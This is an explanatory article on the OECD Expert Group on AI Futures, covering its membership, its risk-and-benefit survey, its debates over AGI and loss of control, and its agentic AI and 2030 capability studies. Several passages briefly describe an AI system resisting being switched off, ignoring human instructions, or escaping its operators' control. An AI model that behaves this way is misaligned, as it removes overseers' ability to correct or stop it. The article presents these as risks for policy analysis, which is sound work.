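# The OECD Expert Group on AI Futures and its 2024 report on AI risks and benefits

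## How the expert group was formed and who belongs to it

The OECD Expert Group on AI Futures advises the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on the possible medium- and long-term effects of artificial intelligence and on how governments can prepare for them. The group first met in July 2023. Its survey and discussions informed the OECD paper *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (the "2024 report"), dated 14 November 2024, which lists ten priority benefits, ten priority risks and ten policy priorities.

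The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation that had 38 member countries when the group began. Its staff analyse economic and social policy, and its members sometimes agree on common standards. Most of these standards, including the 2019 OECD AI Principles, are not legally binding. Policy papers carry even less weight, since they offer advice that governments can ignore. The OECD runs its AI work largely through its AI Policy Observatory, OECD.AI, which tracks national policies and convenes several expert groups. Most of these groups deal with present problems such as AI incidents or privacy. The Futures group uses strategic foresight, a planning method that considers several plausible futures instead of predicting one.

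### From a closed workshop to a standing group

OECD staff were asking researchers about the long-term future well before the group existed. The OECD's *AI Futures* page lists a roundtable with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on "AI by 2032" in January 2022. But a closed workshop on 20 October 2022 best explains the group's later interests. The OECD's AI Unit and Strategic Foresight Unit held it under an initiative called Anticipating and Managing Emerging Global Existential Risks. (An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.) The OECD put its notes of the discussion online in March 2023.

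Eleven outside experts took part. Four came from AI companies: Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Jade Leung of OpenAI, and two DeepMind researchers. Most of the other seven worked for organisations concerned with catastrophic or long-term risk, such as Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The experts agreed that future AI could produce critical risks, potentially existential ones, and that governments should pay attention. They worried about narrow systems in weapons or critical infrastructure as well as superhuman machines. They also thought that safety assurance had fallen behind capabilities, and they wanted the OECD to be a neutral authority that gathers knowledge about AI risk.

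Because of who was invited, the participants' agreement is weak evidence of what AI experts in general believed. The OECD was open about the selection, adding a note to the participant list that described the event as an initial scoping discussion among people focused on long-term risks, with broader input to come.

The expert group was a large part of that broader input. In a concept note, the OECD asked for the group's views on milestones in advanced AI, medium- and long-term benefits and risks, policy responses, good practice in AI safety, and where systems already in use might lead. The note also included a paragraph on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the OECD defined as AI that could surpass human intelligence in a wide range of activities. The OECD wrote that views differed on how likely AGI was and when it might arrive, but it saw "broad consensus among experts that the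 possibility of AGI should be planned for" and that its risks should be mitigated well before anyone develops it.

That was a fairly bold sentence for an intergovernmental body in 2023, but it doesn't show that the members expected AGI. Someone who thinks AGI is improbable can still favour a contingency plan, and the members disagreed about AGI from their first meeting onwards.

The co-chairs announced the group on the OECD's blog on 12 July 2023, the day before that meeting. They wrote that expert opinion on AI's future ranged from a golden age to an extinction-level risk, and that they had deliberately recruited people with different positions on current debates in the field, as well as different genders, regions and professions. The OECD had already used feedback from its Working Party on AI Governance, the official body in which government delegates from member countries examine AI policy,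 to draw up the group's proposed vision. The group would first take stock of risks, benefits and policies, then produce a ranking and a set of scenarios, and finally make recommendations to governments.

### The co-chairs and the OECD staff behind them

Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi and Michael Schönstein have chaired the group since the start. Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and directs the Centre for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence there. Rossi is an IBM Fellow and leads the company's work on AI ethics. Schönstein, a German civil servant, ran strategic foresight at the Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs when the group first met. By September 2023 he had moved to the Federal Chancellery as head of general digital policy. The OECD's *Liste des participants au groupe d'experts de l'OCDE sur l'IA (ONE AI)* names him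 as a German participant in its earlier expert work on AI. His old ministry also supported an OECD programme on AI and work, which included foresight.

Two OECD teams run the group: the AI team and the Strategic Foresight Unit. Karine Perset headed the AI team in 2023, when it was part of the digital economy division. The team has since become the core of a separate Division on AI and Emerging Digital Technologies. Perset was that division's acting head in November 2024 and its deputy head by early 2026, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is and the gaps no one admits*. The Strategic Foresight Unit is part of the Secretary-General's office and contributes the scenario methods. Duncan Cass-Beggs led the unit at the time of the 2022 workshop. He then left to run the Global AI Risk Initiative at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank,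 but continued to attend the group's meetings. Rafał Kierzenkowski became the OECD's senior counsellor for foresight.

There was also some overlap between the workshop's attendees and the staff. Hamish Hobbs attended in 2022 as an adviser at Longview Philanthropy, was advising both Longview and the Foresight Unit by July 2023, and later drafted OECD papers for the unit.

### The membership

At the first meeting, on 13 July 2023, the OECD counted 54 experts from at least 21 countries, about a third of them women. The attendance list also has 54 names, but four are OECD staff, so the OECD may have included them in its count, or the totals may match by coincidence. By June 2024 the group had grown to more than 65 experts.

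The July list is as varied as the co-chairs had promised. Attendees from industry included Jade Leung, OpenAI's governance lead; Nicklas Lundblad of DeepMind; Laurens van der Maaten of Meta AI; and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Two British officials attended, along with one each from Germany, Japan, Israel and the European Commission. Attendees known for work on existential risk included Toby Ord of Oxford, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Cambridge centre and Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much AI safety research, also attended, as did Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer from the Mila institute in Quebec.

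The group also included people whose organisations mostly fight harms AI already causes. Sarah Myers West was managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. Daniel Leufer worked for the digital-rights group Access Now, Pam Dixon had founded the World Privacy Forum, and Rumman Chowdhury was a responsible-AI fellow at Harvard. It is unusual for an intergovernmental panel to include both Ord and Myers West, and this mix makes any point the members agreed on more interesting than the agreement at the 2022 workshop.

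Still, seven of the eleven outside experts from that workshop were on the July 2023 list, so the OECD already had contact with people concerned about long-term risk. Going by affiliation, nobody on the list came from a trade union, the US federal government, or an institution in Africa, Latin America, China or India. Some members raised a related concern at the first meeting, warning against an arrangement in which developing countries adopt standards set by the OECD.

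Attendance also changed quickly. The OECD listed 37 people for the second meeting, in September 2023. Four of them were new, including a Slovak government official and the research director of Canada's Vector Institute. The list included no one from OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta or Microsoft, even though members discussed the first results of the survey behind the 2024 report at that meeting. Staff from these companies may well have answered the questionnaire anyway, but the companies' presence in July is poor evidence that they stayed closely involved.

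### Who writes the reports, and who answers for them

The group meets under the Chatham House Rule, which allows participants to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it. The OECD therefore publishes summaries that report opinions without naming who expressed them. The main exception is the third meeting, a scenario exercise in November 2023, for which it published an attributed summary and a video.

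In July 2024 the OECD issued terms of reference for all its AI expert groups. Under these rules, the groups are advisory and are not official OECD bodies, and their members are volunteers who do not speak for the OECD or its staff. Governments and recognised business, union, civil-society and technical bodies nominate experts, and the co-chairs decide whom to invite. The co-chairs and staff can also bring in people with special expertise. Members serve one-year terms that usually depend on their jobs, so a 2023 attendance list is an unreliable guide to later membership. The OECD does not pay members or cover their travel to meetings, which presumably favours those whose employers count the hours as work.

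The OECD's staff, known as the Secretariat, draft the reports. The co-chairs aim for full consensus, meaning no member speaks against a document, but they can accept rough consensus, which requires agreement from at least half the participants plus one. In a group of 65, about 34 people would be enough, even if the rest objected. If the group does not reach rough consensus, the Secretariat may still use the discussion, provided it describes the disagreement neutrally.

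The 2024 report followed a process that Rossi described to members in June 2024, according to the OECD's summary of the fifth meeting. Members would comment on the draft, the Secretariat would incorporate their comments, and delegates of the Working Party on AI Governance would review the result before publication. The text is therefore the Secretariat's, revised after comments from experts and reviewed by representatives of the governments it addresses. The OECD classes it as a policy paper "informed by insights from the Expert Group", so it would be inaccurate to cite it as a statement signed by Bengio, Leung or Myers West.

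Members worried that this process might leave dissenting views out of the group's publications. At their first meeting, they asked the OECD to respect diverging views and not to force a consensus. They raised the issue again sixteen months later at the sixth meeting, held on 14 November 2024, the day the 2024 report came out. Participants suggested that the group needed a clear procedure for internal disagreements and publications that could reflect them. One expert proposed publishing the spread of members' answers instead of a consensus position.

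The OECD's mandate sets a stricter limit. When a member complained in June 2024 that national security had played little part in the discussions, the Secretariat replied that defence lies outside the organisation's remit, which restricts what it can recommend. Military uses had concerned the experts from the beginning. AI in weapons systems, above all cyber weapons, is the first danger listed in the notes of the 2022 workshop. The remit still allowed the 2024 report to cover cyberattacks as a risk to civilian life, but advice on autonomous weapons or AI in military command would have to come from elsewhere.

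### The merger with GPAI, and the group since 2025

In July 2024 the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative that had run its own expert projects, formed a combined partnership under the GPAI name. Its members include countries outside the OECD. When its council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, the co-chairs were ministers from Korea, an OECD member, and Singapore, a non-member (GPAI, 2026).

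The merger gave more people a say in the expert group's agenda. The group's sixth meeting came directly after a GPAI plenary, and GPAI delegates could take part. According to the OECD's summary (2025), Yuko Harayama, head of GPAI's expert support centre in Tokyo, presented the project ideas for 2025, which were AI agents, red lines in high-risk industries, and safety by design. GPAI's member governments were reviewing the same proposals in parallel. The experts preferred to build on what they thought the group did best, and their discussion moved towards scenarios of how AI capabilities might develop and affect particular sectors.

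They took this up at the seventh meeting, on 17 March 2025. According to the OECD (2025), the three original co-chairs were still in place and planned two sub-groups, one on capability scenarios and one on agentic AI, meaning systems that use tools and take actions with some autonomy. Both topics led to publications in February 2026. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) developed four scenarios, from stalled to accelerating progress, and thanked the Futures group's members for their comments. They also thanked delegations from Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia, which are not OECD members, so the merger had brought in more governments to comment on drafts. The other paper, on agentic AI, came from a separate Expert Group on Agentic AI, according to the OECD's *What agentic AI is and does*.

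It is harder to establish whether the Futures group is still active. It held seven official meetings in its first twenty months, roughly one every three months, although the concept note had planned for one every six to eight weeks. In January 2026, the latest meeting summary on the OECD's list was for March 2025. In late November 2026, the AI Futures page still described the group's work in the present tense, but the newest group meeting on that page was from November 2023, so the wording is probably more a sign that the page hasn't been updated than that the group is active. The last public evidence of the members working together is the acknowledgement in the scenarios paper.

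The group seems to exist formally but to have become inactive, and OECD staff seem to have taken over its scenario work. Russell, Rossi and Schönstein were last confirmed as its leaders in March 2025.

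## How the survey led to ten priority risks and ten benefits

The ten risks and ten benefits in the 2024 report began as a longer list. OECD staff collected possible long-term effects of AI from existing research and expert opinion, and the OECD invited public comments on its first findings. The expert group discussed the idea of a survey at its first meeting. Members then suggested and checked items in their own time, producing a questionnaire of 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 "solutions", such as liability rules or bans on certain uses of AI. The survey began in August 2023, and staff showed members the early results in September.

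### The two scores

Members gave every item two scores from 0 to 10, so a complete response required 262 scores. Some members told the OECD that the questionnaire might need shortening before a wider audience could use it.

The importance score was a member's opinion of how important it was for governments to focus on an item, weighing both the size of its effects and their probability. The OECD described what the even-numbered points meant:

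- 0: in no way important
- 2: marginally important
- 4: somewhat important
- 6: important, but not among the most important issues
- 8: among the most important issues for governments and the international community
- 10: the most important issue of all

A member who took the scale literally and gave cyberattacks a 10 would be placing them above war, poverty and climate change, and could not give any other item a 10. Many members probably just compared the items with each other. The scores could still rank the items, but it's hard to know what an average of 7 would mean outside the survey.

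Combining size and probability in one number also loses information. Suppose one member thinks an AI failure that shuts down a power grid would be catastrophic but very unlikely, while another thinks such failures will be common but brief. Both might answer 5, though they would want governments to prepare for different things.

For the actionability score, the OECD asked members to assume that political will existed and to judge how much difference a group of like-minded countries could make. Members were to consider feasibility, complexity, money and technical ability, preferably over the next 10 to 20 years. A 0 meant governments had no meaningful way to affect the item, even together. A 5 meant they had some influence, but success might be partial, uncertain or unusually costly. A 10 meant near certainty that they could almost entirely remove the risk, secure the benefit or carry out the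 solution on their own.

A high actionability score therefore does not predict that governments will act. The phrase "like-minded" could also lower some scores. If rival countries are racing to build AI, the governments that most need to reach an agreement may not be like-minded. A member could give that item a low score for this reason alone, while believing that a wider agreement would work well.

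### Quadrants and disagreement

The OECD used the two scores to place each item in one of four quadrants. It later renamed three of them.

| | Lower actionability | Higher actionability |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher importance** | Heightened attention needed (first "dedicated attention needed") | Policy opportunities (first "low-hanging fruit") |
| **Lower importance** | Not high priority (first "not worth it") | Nice to haves |

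The OECD also calculated the variance of each item, which measures how far the answers spread around their average. Variance is the average of the squared distances between each answer and that average.

In an invented example, ten members all rate one risk 7, while five rate another risk 10 and five rate it 4. Both risks average 7. The variance is 0 for the first, because everyone gave the same answer, and 9 for the second, because every answer is 3 points from the average. A ranking by average would put the two risks level, although half the members consider the second the most important issue of all and half consider it only somewhat important.

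The OECD's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024), a chapter of its *Digital Economy Outlook*, reports that some survey respondents rated loss of control among the most important risks, while others rated it among the least important. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct or stop advanced AI. Averaging the ratings could have made it look as if everyone was mildly concerned.

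The summary of the September meeting contains no scores, because answers were still arriving, and it doesn't give the number of respondents. The group had about 54 members when the survey began, so there were probably not many more respondents than that. The 166 participants mentioned in the OECD's summary of the November 2024 meeting answered a separate survey, on thresholds for advanced AI. With 54 respondents, one person changing an answer from 0 to 10 would raise the average by almost 0.2 points. Two items close to the edge of a top ten could easily swap places, so we could conclude very little from a narrow miss.

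### From 131 items to ten of each

In September 2023 the OECD planned to publish the final results in two reports, one on risks and benefits and the other on solutions. By June 2024 it had a draft of a single report covering all three. Co-chair Francesca Rossi told members that the group had identified 38 risks, 21 benefits and 66 policy options, as the solutions were now called. That was five fewer risks and one fewer policy option than when the survey began. The OECD's summary of her presentation includes no reason for the change, but staff may have merged items that overlapped.

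Rossi said the report would prioritise the ten "most important" items of each kind. This suggests that importance counted for more than actionability, but it isn't a formula for choosing the items. Rossi credited the longer lists to research and discussion as well as the survey, and the OECD describes the report in its abstract as distilling research and expert insights. Staff probably influenced the final choice, at least by deciding how to group and word the items.

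The OECD did give an exact rule for a different task. To build scenarios for the group's November 2023 meeting, staff used the 20% of items with the highest importance scores, provided that they were also in the top half of the actionability scale. It would be a mistake to assume that the same rule produced the top tens. But the scenarios are useful evidence of what scored well early on. From these items, staff described six undesirable futures:

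- nobody governs high-risk models properly
- technical tools for safe and ethical AI are lacking
- malicious actors often misuse AI
- international competition drives a race to the bottom on safety
- a select few receive the benefits
- AI concentrates power in harmful ways

All six reappear in recognisable form among the ten risks published fourteen months later, so the early results seem to have carried through. Only two of the published risks, surveillance and accidents in critical systems, have no obvious counterpart in the earlier list.

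The ten priority risks were chosen from 38 candidates, or about a quarter of them, compared with nearly half of the 21 candidate benefits. A place among the ten benefits is therefore weaker evidence that members thought an item stood out than a place among the ten risks.

### The ten risks

The OECD's *AI's potential futures*, an online article about the report, explains how each of the ten risks could cause harm.

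| Risk | How the harm comes about |
|---|---|
| 1. Sophisticated cyber threats | AI automates attacks and lowers the skill they require, for instance by writing convincing phishing messages or finding weaknesses in energy grids. |
| 2. Manipulation and disinformation | Political campaigns can spread realistic fake content on a large scale, and later perhaps invent whole online communities. Trust in media and democratic institutions falls. |
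| 3. Competitive race dynamics | Companies and countries put speed before safety, test too little and release harmful systems. |
| 4. Misaligned objectives | Developers struggle to specify objectives that match human intent and values. The harm grows, possibly to catastrophe, as systems become more autonomous. |
| 5. Excessive power concentration | A few companies in a few countries control advanced AI and the computing it needs. Others come to depend on them, and the owners may turn market control into political power. |
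| 6. Incidents and disasters in critical systems | Errors lead to wrong diagnoses, traffic accidents, financial collapse or the loss of water and electricity. |
| 7. Invasive surveillance and loss of privacy | Facial recognition and real-time censorship let authorities track people and restrict their freedom. |
| 8. Government incapacity to keep up | Rules fall behind the technology, which leaves safety problems unaddressed and makes it unclear who is liable. |
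| 9. Opacity and accountability issues | People cannot explain the decisions of many AI systems, so they struggle to find and correct harmful behaviour. |
| 10. Exacerbation of inequality | Richer countries and people can use AI more readily, and the gap between rich and poor widens. |

The numbers come from the OECD's article, which doesn't present them as a ranking, and the OECD doesn't seem to treat the order as meaningful. The abstract of the 2024 report mentions five of the risks in the same order as the article, but it puts investment in AI safety, the article's sixth policy priority, ahead of risk management, its fourth. It would be wrong to cite the report as evidence that experts consider cyberattacks the greatest danger from AI, or inequality the smallest of the ten.

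The list also mixes causes with effects, so a government could not deal with the ten risks one at a time. A race between companies can lead to poor testing, which can lead to an accident in a hospital or a power grid. Slow regulation makes both more likely, and opacity makes the fault harder to find. The OECD acknowledges part of this by calling opacity a "cross-cutting risk" that can worsen many of the others. The overlap also makes the scores harder to interpret, because a member worried about power cuts could have rated accidents, races or opacity highly.

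The timescale isn't very clear either. The 2024 report is about potential future risks, yet the article describes all ten as present today. Several entries start from a current problem and extend it. The entry on power begins with the market position of a few companies and ends with authoritarian rule. The entry on misalignment gives the example of a tool for screening job applications that repeats past discrimination, then goes on to mention catastrophe. This helps governments, which can start with the problem they already have, but it is unclear which version of each risk members had in mind when they rated it.

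Some well-known worries have no entry of their own among the ten risks, including large-scale job loss, AI-assisted biological weapons, and AI's use of energy and water. Preparing workers for disruption is, however, one of the ten policy priorities. Members may still have thought the omitted risks important, since up to 28 of the 38 risks were left out.

Cyberattack is one of the easier items to check against events, because security researchers keep records of software flaws and known attacks. The number of recorded flaws would be a poor test by itself, because it could rise when defenders, such as an energy grid's operator, use AI to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. The share of flaws that attackers exploit is closer to the harm that the OECD describes, but even a steady share would mean more exploited flaws if the total kept growing. For example, if attackers exploited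 1% of flaws, an increase from 50,000 to 100,000 flaws would raise the number exploited from 500 to 1,000. Neither measure would capture phishing, which deceives people and doesn't need a software flaw.

### The ten benefits and their mirror images

The first benefit in the OECD's article is faster scientific progress. Its example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. The second is economic growth, with estimates ranging from a 1–7% rise in global GDP by 2033 to a tenfold increase over several decades if someone builds artificial general intelligence. The OECD calls the tenfold figure speculative. The 7% figure matches a Goldman Sachs estimate for generative AI that the OECD cites in its *Digital Economy Outlook* chapter. Because these forecasts differ so much, two members of the expert group could both rate growth as very important while expecting very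 different amounts of it.

The other eight benefits are:

- less poverty and inequality
- help with global challenges such as climate change
- better decisions and forecasts
- better production and distribution of information
- more personalised healthcare and education
- better jobs, as AI takes over repetitive and dangerous tasks
- citizens and civil society groups that are better able to monitor those in power
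- more transparent and accountable institutions

Several of the benefits are the reverse of a listed risk. The clearest example is inequality, which appears in both lists. AI could reduce poverty by raising farm yields in developing countries and making essential services easier to reach, but only if the gains are widely shared. If access stays with those who are already rich, AI widens the gap. The OECD makes this connection in its entry on poverty.

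Similarly, tools that collect and distribute reliable data can also produce disinformation, and they become cheaper for both purposes. AI could help the public examine government data and expose waste, but officials become less accountable when they rely on systems that nobody can explain. The entry on jobs includes a warning that employers could use AI to monitor staff in ways that undermine their rights.

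The importance score measured how much attention members thought governments should give an item, so a member could, without contradiction, give high scores to both the hope that AI will reduce inequality and the fear that it will increase it. The scores don't show which outcome members expected. Even if risks scored higher than benefits overall, this wouldn't show that the group was pessimistic about AI.

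### The members' own objections

Risks scored somewhat higher than benefits in the early results. According to the OECD's summary of the September meeting, some members attributed this to people favouring what they already know, and argued that AI safety had scored well partly because it was easy to grasp. Staff replied that later work would have a narrower focus and use scenarios to help members think about less familiar futures.

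That reply did not correct the scores already given. But many members worked on AI safety for a living, so their high scores may have come from knowledge as much as from familiarity. The objection seems right about the benefits, though. Almost all of the ten extend things that AI was already doing in 2023, or that people already expected of it. Apart from the tenfold growth figure, little in the list would have surprised a reader at the time.

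Members also said that the survey had focused on the impact of AI and neglected the speed of change. A society can adapt to a large change much more easily over twenty years than over two. The actionability question added to the problem by suggesting a single period of 10 to 20 years for every item. Staff promised forecasting work with more focus on timing. In June 2024 Rafał Kierzenkowski told members about an exercise with the forecasting company Hypermind, which would compare experts' probabilities with those of "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records who need not be AI specialists. The OECD planned to send the invitations in July, when members already had a draft of the 2024 report, so the forecasts probably came too late to affect the choice of the ten risks. The list did cover speed indirectly, through the risk that governments fail to keep up.

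Members also worried that readers would take low actionability to mean low priority. A problem can be extremely important precisely because nobody knows how to solve it, and it may need research money more urgently than one with a ready answer. The Secretariat agreed to explain the term more clearly in its reports, and "heightened attention needed" is a sensible label for such items. But the members' concern was justified, because staff had just used low actionability as a reason to leave important items out of the scenarios.

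Members also wanted more work on their disagreements. They suggested repeating the survey to see whether opinions had changed, or using the Oxford Process, in which scholars debate a controversial topic until they agree on a fair description of what divides them. Staff said they would consider a repeat survey and would let members review drafts for fairness. Reviewing drafts is a weaker safeguard than the Oxford Process because members can only react to the Secretariat's wording.

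At the June 2024 meeting, a participant who did not want the group to jump to a focus on artificial general intelligence proposed assessing the evidence for each risk and prioritizing those with the best support and the largest impact. This objection is more basic than the others because the survey recorded what members believed, and neither clearer labels nor a second round of scoring would show whether they had good grounds for those beliefs. However, the risks with the most evidence are usually those that have already caused harm, and the OECD had set up the group to look further ahead.

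## How the group dealt with loss of control and human-level AI

None of the ten risks in the 2024 report is titled "loss of control", although some survey respondents had rated it among the most important risks. The report covers catastrophe under other headings, mainly "misaligned objectives". The OECD's article on the report gives only one example under that heading, a recruitment tool that repeats past discrimination.

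That tool is misaligned, but nobody has lost control of it, because an employer who notices the bias can stop using it immediately. People who worry about loss of control are thinking of a system that its operators can't correct even after they notice the problem. It might act too quickly or have spread too widely. It might also resist their efforts, since a capable system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if nobody switches it off. A reader would struggle to see from the recruitment example alone how misalignment could cause a catastrophe.

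Two more of the ten risks, competitive races and failures in critical systems, supply some of what is missing. Together with misaligned objectives, they form a fairly standard account of how people might lose control of AI, in which a developer in a hurry puts a badly tested system with the wrong objectives in charge of something essential. In its article, the OECD treats the three risks separately and mentions AGI by name only once, in its entry on economic growth.

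The term "loss of control" had divided the group's members, so the choice of "misalignment" as the heading may have been partly diplomatic. "Misalignment" covers both a biased recruitment tool and a superhuman system beyond human control, so members who disagreed about the second could still agree that misalignment belonged on the list.

### The argument over AGI

According to the OECD's summary, members disagreed from the first meeting over whether AGI was possible, whether it might threaten humanity's existence, and how much time to spend on it when narrower systems were already causing concern. One member thought narrowing the disagreement about existential risk would help drive policy. Some others thought governments already tended to regulate too early, based on hypothetical harms.

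In September 2023 one expert wanted AI's broad effects on society to take priority over AI safety questions, which the expert considered narrower, partly because countries in the Global South had different needs. Another agreed that good governance was the final goal but argued that safety work would make governments better able to regulate. The OECD also recorded that experts seemed to agree that a complete ban on advanced AI would be harmful and that more controlled release might help. A member who doubted that AGI would arrive could therefore support some of the same controls as one who feared it.

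The group had less success with the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, which people often use to argue for a treaty. One expert thought the analogy broke down quickly because AI's harms are invisible and embedded in society. Others replied that radiation is invisible too. Whether inspectors can measure something is probably a better test than whether it is visible. They can count missiles and weigh uranium, but it is much less obvious what they would count in a data centre. By June 2024 the group had a draft paper on such analogies.

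The group discussed AGI most fully at its meeting on 25 June 2024, where the subject came up throughout, according to the OECD. Several members wanted the group to study what AGI would mean and how to prepare for it. They asked what would happen if it arrived by 2027 or sooner, as some experts and industry leaders predicted. Several participants proposed a dedicated workstream, with scenarios covering both alignment with human preferences and the risk that people would struggle to keep control. Some also pointed out that AI companies had made AGI their stated mission and that the press was covering it, so governments would need help understanding the debate whatever the group thought of it.

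The sceptics had several separate objections:

- The group had no agreed definition of AGI, and some members doubted that the concept was coherent.
- AGI already received too much attention, from people who expected doom and from people who expected utopia.
- Large technology companies often promoted the subject to help them raise money.
- Early reactions to generative AI may have overestimated what it could do.
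- Narrower systems could cause tremendous problems without ever becoming AGI.

The point about money is a good reason to discount companies' claims about their own products. It has little bearing on whether AGI is possible, and academics with nothing to sell had raised the same concern. The lack of a definition is a more serious problem for a government, which can hardly prepare for something nobody could recognise. The last objection is right, but the worry about control remains, because an AI agent with access to bank accounts and servers could escape its operators' control while still being worse than people at most things.

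One member suggested that the group avoid the all-or-nothing argument by imagining "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities improve dramatically and others hardly change. For example, language models might become far more capable but still make up facts.

The co-chairs and the Secretariat also proposed that the group examine its own disagreements. Rossi told the meeting that this could help policymakers understand the different angles, and she gave the debate over loss of control as an example. The project would have suited such a mixed group well, and it could have shown readers which disagreements were about facts and which were about priorities. But it wasn't among the three projects that members considered in November 2024, and neither of the studies launched in March 2025 addressed it directly.

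### Why the group turned to capabilities

A presentation at the November meeting helps to explain the change of direction. Yoshua Bengio and his Mila colleague Benjamin Prud'homme showed members a draft of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which followed from the 2023 Bletchley Declaration. According to the OECD's summary, the draft found that experts differ on some risks mainly because they disagree about how fast AI's capabilities will advance. If so, a study of future capabilities would address the main cause of those differences. One expert at the meeting also said that the group had to understand the technology before it could predict its effects.

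Two people might agree that AI will match human abilities by 2030 and still disagree about whether anyone could control it. Control would depend heavily on how developers had trained the AI, what access they had given it and how closely they monitored it.

Some members saw this difficulty when Schönstein presented the plan in March 2025. He proposed four levels of capability: a plateau, incremental advance, substantial advance and transformative advance. The group would gather evidence for and against each and compare how likely they were. According to the OECD, several experts objected that a single scale of capability left out too much. The future could also vary greatly with whether systems shared human values, how reliable they were and how much agency they had. It would depend too on who owned the leading models and how governments regulated them. Other experts replied that scenarios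 with so many variables would be impossible to compare.

The compromise was to start with technical capabilities and leave deployment and access for later. This made the study manageable but postponed examining most of the factors that determine whether people stay in control.

Members also questioned the original target year of 2035, because AI might advance extremely quickly and governments needed to know what could happen by 2030. The final paper used 2030.

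### What the agentic AI study produced

The other study launched in March 2025 dealt more directly with control. Rossi described systems made of language models, tools and planning software whose parts interact, sometimes without the user's full control. These systems could book flights, transfer money and choose which resources to use. Members asked who would be liable if such a system disregarded human instructions. They also worried about errors that compound over many steps. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time and never corrects itself, it has about a 36% chance of completing twenty steps without a mistake. Participants therefore wanted people to review the system's work at critical points.

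The result was *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a paper by OECD staff members Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto, published on 13 February 2026. It mostly defines terms. An AI agent perceives its environment and acts on it with some autonomy, using tools to pursue goals. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that split up a complex objective and work on it for long periods with little supervision. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* presents this distinction as a foundation for later work, which could classify systems by autonomy, adaptiveness and scale of impact.

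The most useful part for the question of control is a four-level scale of autonomy, which PPC Land describes. At the first level, the system recommends an action and a person decides whether to take it. At the second, the system acts only after a person approves. At the third, it acts unless a person stops it, and at the fourth, it acts without human involvement. The third level can easily look safer than it is, because the right to intervene offers little protection if the agent finishes before anyone notices what it is doing, or if one person is supervising hundreds of agents.

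Aranda and Sugimoto also distinguished autonomy from agency, which they defined as the ability to form goals and adapt a long-term strategy. A thermostat has autonomy but not agency. They took their evidence on uptake from a Stack Overflow survey with more than 49,000 responses, in which about half of respondents used AI agents at work or planned to. More than 80% were concerned about the accuracy of agents, and a similar share about security and privacy. These figures are about developers' opinions, so they don't show how often agents ignore instructions, which members had asked about.

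### Four scenarios for 2030

For the capabilities study, Hobbs and colleagues reviewed research, interviewed nine technical experts and extended existing trends to mid-2030, using information available up to October 2025. Much of their evidence consists of "task lengths", meaning how long a human expert would need to complete each task. An AI system's score is the length of task it completes at least half the time.

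| Scenario | Software tasks in mid-2030 | Assumption about growth | What people still do | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 4 hours | The 2025 length doubles once, then stops | Write detailed prompts, supply context, review results | Airliner speeds after 1960 |
| Progress slows | 2 days | Each doubling takes 30% longer | Define tasks, review important decisions | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
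| Progress continues | 24 days | Doublings keep their current pace | Set general directions and limits | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Over a month | Each doubling is 10% faster | Collaborate where necessary | DNA sequencing costs, 2000–2020 |

The 24 days seem to be 24-hour days rather than working days. The stall scenario implies a task length of about 2 hours in 2025, and the past trend was a doubling every seven months. Eight doublings fit between October 2025 and mid-2030, which would turn 2 hours into 512, or about 21 days of 24 hours each. Someone working eight hours a day would need about 72 working days, or more than three months, to do 24 such days of work.

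A 50% success rate is a low standard for work that nobody checks. When evaluators required an 80% success rate, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, could manage software tasks of only 26 minutes. Progress was also very uneven across types of task. In the stall scenario, a system that can handle 4 hours of programming can handle only 4 minutes of navigating real websites.

Each scenario is also scored from 1 to 5 on nine human abilities, including language, creativity and handling physical objects. A 5 is roughly human level. In late 2024 the best systems scored 2 or 3 on all nine. In the scenario where progress accelerates, they reach 5 on the seven abilities that don't involve robotics and 4 on the other two.

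This let Hobbs and colleagues avoid the old argument about how to define AGI. In their AGI variant, AI scores 5 on all nine abilities. In the superintelligence variant, it exceeds human level on the seven non-robotic abilities and matches it on the physical ones. A government can at least check whether an AI meets these definitions. The AGI definition is demanding, though, because an AI that outperformed people at every desk job would not qualify if its robots were still clumsy. People could have trouble controlling such an AI well before it counted as AGI.

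The paper also describes scenarios similar to the "mediocre futures" idea from June 2024. In one, AI becomes much better at reasoning and creative work but still can't retain what it learns from experience. In another, it excels at digital tasks but has very limited physical abilities.

The accelerating scenario comes closest to describing loss of control. In it, AI systems pursue broad strategic goals and can revise them as circumstances change. Yet none of the nine scores measures whether people could overrule or stop such a system, so two systems could have identical scores even if people could control only one of them.

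### Plausible, but how likely?

The March 2025 plan included assessing the likelihood of each scenario, but Hobbs and colleagues decided against assigning probabilities because they thought the uncertainty was too great. The interviewed experts mostly expected something between slowing and continuing progress. Some thought superintelligence was plausible by 2030, while others were sceptical that AI would match human abilities even over several decades. All of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible, and they had little confidence in their own predictions.

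There were respectable arguments both that AI progress might stall and that it might continue. Training models to reason works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming, and the gains may not carry over to messier work. But researchers had been finding better algorithms for years and would probably find more. Estimates also suggested that by 2030 developers could train models with 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4 used, although electricity supply might become a limit around then.

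Acceleration depends partly on how much AI helps to build better AI, and studies of how AI affects developers' speed conflicted. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, developers with AI assistants completed tasks 26% faster. In a different trial, experienced developers working in their own area of expertise were about 20% slower with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. All these trials used tools available by 2025, so their results are a poor guide to what later systems can do.

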